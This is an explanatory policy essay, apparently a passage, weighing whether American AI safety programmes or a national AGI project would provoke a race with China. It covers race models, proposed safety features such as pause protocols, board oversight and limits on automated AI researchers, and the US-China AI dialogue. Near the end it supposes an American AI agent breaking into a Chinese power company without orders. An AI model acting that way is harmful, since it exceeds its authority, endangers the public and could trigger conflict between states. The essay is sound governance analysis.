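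Publishing everything is only a partial answer. It may calm the rival, which lowers e, but if a safety method also improves performance, the rival can use it to catch up, which lowers Δ. In the formula, cutting both e and Δ by a quarter leaves s unchanged.

### Would mobilisation provoke a race?

The objection that mobilisation provokes competition is weaker when the rival has little room to speed up. Many people who want the United States to race describe the situation as a *prisoner's dilemma*, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. If they are right, China will go as fast as it can in any case, so an American safety programme cannot make it go faster. Two of Rendall's co-authors had rejected this description in *Against racing to AGI* (2025), arguing that racing makes the opponent more likely to race too.

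In the example, mobilisation that ends with a fully hostile rival gives a safety level of 0.40. This is down from 0.50 if the rival was fairly calm at first, but up from 0.30 if it was already fully hostile. The objection is therefore most serious if China is not yet racing.

Rendall and colleagues think China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence, but other analysts of Chinese policy disagree. Misjudging China's intentions could do serious harm. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe examined when states use dangerous new technology. They found that if two rivals are only moderately hostile, or the laggard is not very capable, the laggard holds back unless it catches up with the leader. A programme that turned a moderate rival into a bitter one could remove that restraint.

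Rendall and colleagues still want the United States to do more safety work, both alone and with other countries, while avoiding anything that might start a race. Alexander adds that visible American concern might strengthen the people in China who want more attention to safety. A programme that works on testing, publishes most of its results and leaves model-building to the companies gives a rival little to fear. But if the same government also says that it intends to reach superintelligence first, the rival will probably believe that statement despite the safety programme.

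### The case for one national project

Some proposals would go beyond moving researchers and merge a country's frontier developers into one government project. Those developers would no longer race one another, and the government could halt the work with one order. But a few people would control a very powerful technology, and other countries would have more reason for alarm.

Armstrong and colleagues' model supports the first benefit. When *n* teams know one another's capabilities, and chance sets each capability between 0 and μ (mu), the result is:

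*chance of disaster = 1 − μ/[e(n + 1)]*

This holds when μ is no greater than e. If μ and e are both 0.5, five teams have an 83 per cent chance of disaster. If four of the five are American and merge, leaving two teams, the chance falls to 67 per cent. But if the merger doubles enmity to 1, the chance returns to 83 per cent. The calculation leaves out the possibility that combining the companies' computers and staff would give the new project a bigger lead over China.

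More recent work also finds that mergers do not always help. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* describes a critical number of competing firms above which firms race even though they expect reaching AGI to leave them worse off. Mergers, or the entry of a cautious public developer, can help in some conditions.

In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) compared a US national project with light regulation of private companies. The ratings are their own judgements, and they work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which favours an international halt to frontier AI development.

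| Risk | National project | Light regulation |
|---|---|---|
| Losing control of AI | High | High |
| Misuse by criminals or terrorists | Low | High |
| War between great powers | High | Medium |
| Lasting harmful rule, such as a global dictatorship | High | Medium |

The scores are for a project in which the US government races for control of AI worldwide. A project with a narrower aim might deserve better scores for war and dictatorship. But the commission that advised Congress in 2024 also wanted a project to race to AGI, so this is a reasonable version to judge.

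Making a halt easier helps only if someone is willing to order one. The leaders of the bomb project could have stopped after Germany dropped out of the race, but they carried on. Separate companies can also stop, as OpenAI and Anthropic did for short periods in 2026, although their competitors were free to continue. A national project would remove the problem of domestic competitors continuing during a halt, but foreign competitors could still do so.

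Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, takes no position on whether the United States should have such a project, and asks how to make one less dangerous. Her seven features, which draw on interviews with experts in AI safety and governance, are:

| Feature | What the project would do |
|---|---|
| Information escalation | Report dangerous abilities quickly to its leaders, and protect staff who raise concerns |
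| Pause protocols | Stop when risks pass set limits, and require evidence of safety before each new stage |
| Board oversight | Give technical experts legal power to approve or reject key decisions, such as training a new model |
| Audit and risk monitoring | Have separate teams check how managers handle risk and estimate the chance of catastrophe |
| Geopolitics division | Follow rivals' progress and plan for crises such as threats of attack or a stolen model |
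| Verification project | Develop ways to check that countries are keeping to an agreement that limits AI |
| Automated research plan | Limit what AI researchers may do alone, and prepare safety work for them |

The pause protocols address the problem of momentum most directly. Both technical staff and leaders could call an emergency stop, and the project would need a positive case for safety before it could proceed. Hastings-Woodhouse also wants the project's leaders to be ready to give up the goal of building AGI quickly if the evidence shows they can't do so safely, which would be difficult for people whose careers depend on that goal.

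For reporting, she suggests a system like CRITIC, which American agencies use to send urgent warnings to the president. In its first year, CRITIC cut the delivery time for these messages from nine and a half hours to less than one. Technical staff would also report at regular intervals, whenever the computing power behind a model grew by a set amount, and whenever a model showed an ability on an agreed list. The limits for reporting would be lower than those for stopping, so leaders would have some warning.

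The board is the main defence against concentrated power, and Congress would have to give it legal authority. It would be weak if the president could dismiss its members or if they depended on the project's managers for information. The separate auditors and the protection for dissenting staff would help reduce that dependence. None of this gives a foreign government much reason to trust the project, though the verification work eventually might.

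Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes that the United States, its allies and private companies form a partnership, starting with a pilot. He thinks it would be more legitimate and less threatening than a purely national project, and could lead to agreements with adversaries. Allies would have some power to object to reckless decisions. But China would not be a member, and Belfield's wider plan would deny advanced chips to countries that did not accept international checks, so Beijing might see little difference between the partnership and a national project.

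A government can also reduce domestic racing by setting the same rules for every developer. In the model in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025), weak rules that apply only to companies adapting AI for particular uses can make AI less safe. Suitable standards for both those companies and the developers of the underlying models can improve both safety and performance, because each side can rely on the other to do its part. The government could then combine safety teams for testing and research while leaving the companies to build their own models. It would have less control than it would over a single project, but other countries would have less to fear.

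### The US–China dialogue

China and the United States have started to talk about AI risk, which could help each understand what the other is doing. They held a first dialogue on AI during trade talks in September 2026, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026). During Xi's visit to Washington later that month, they agreed to hold the next round in November and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents, as Xinhua's *Urgent: China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) announced.

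The second round of talks had not yet taken place in mid-November. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* said that Trump and Xi would discuss the incident channel at a summit of Pacific countries on 18 and 19 November. Accounts from before the summit can't show whether the November round took place.

The announced agenda for the US-China AI dialogue does not include shared safety research, and the nearest item is testing. Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) quotes the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, as saying the two sides expected to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release". They also planned to discuss how to keep AI under human judgement. Comparing test methods could help both countries without either revealing how it trains its models, but it would not commit any researchers to safety work.

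The incident channel could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding. If an American AI agent broke into a Chinese power company, Washington could tell Beijing that it had not ordered the attack. The two governments would first have to agree on what counts as an incident and who answers the call. Either government could also use the channel to disclose a large safety programme before the other's spies discovered it, though neither has proposed this.

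The Straits Times quoted Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution as saying that an arms control treaty for AI was very unlikely in the foreseeable future. A smaller bargain might be possible. Stafford and Trager (2022), in *The IAEA Solution*, modelled a pact in which the leader shares some technical discoveries and the laggard agrees not to pursue a dangerous technology. Each side keeps the pact because it would lose by breaking it. When the rewards for winning are high, the bargain works only if the gap between the two falls within a certain range. Safety methods that add little to capability would be a good first offer from the leader, because they would reduce the danger from the laggard's AI without helping the laggard catch up.
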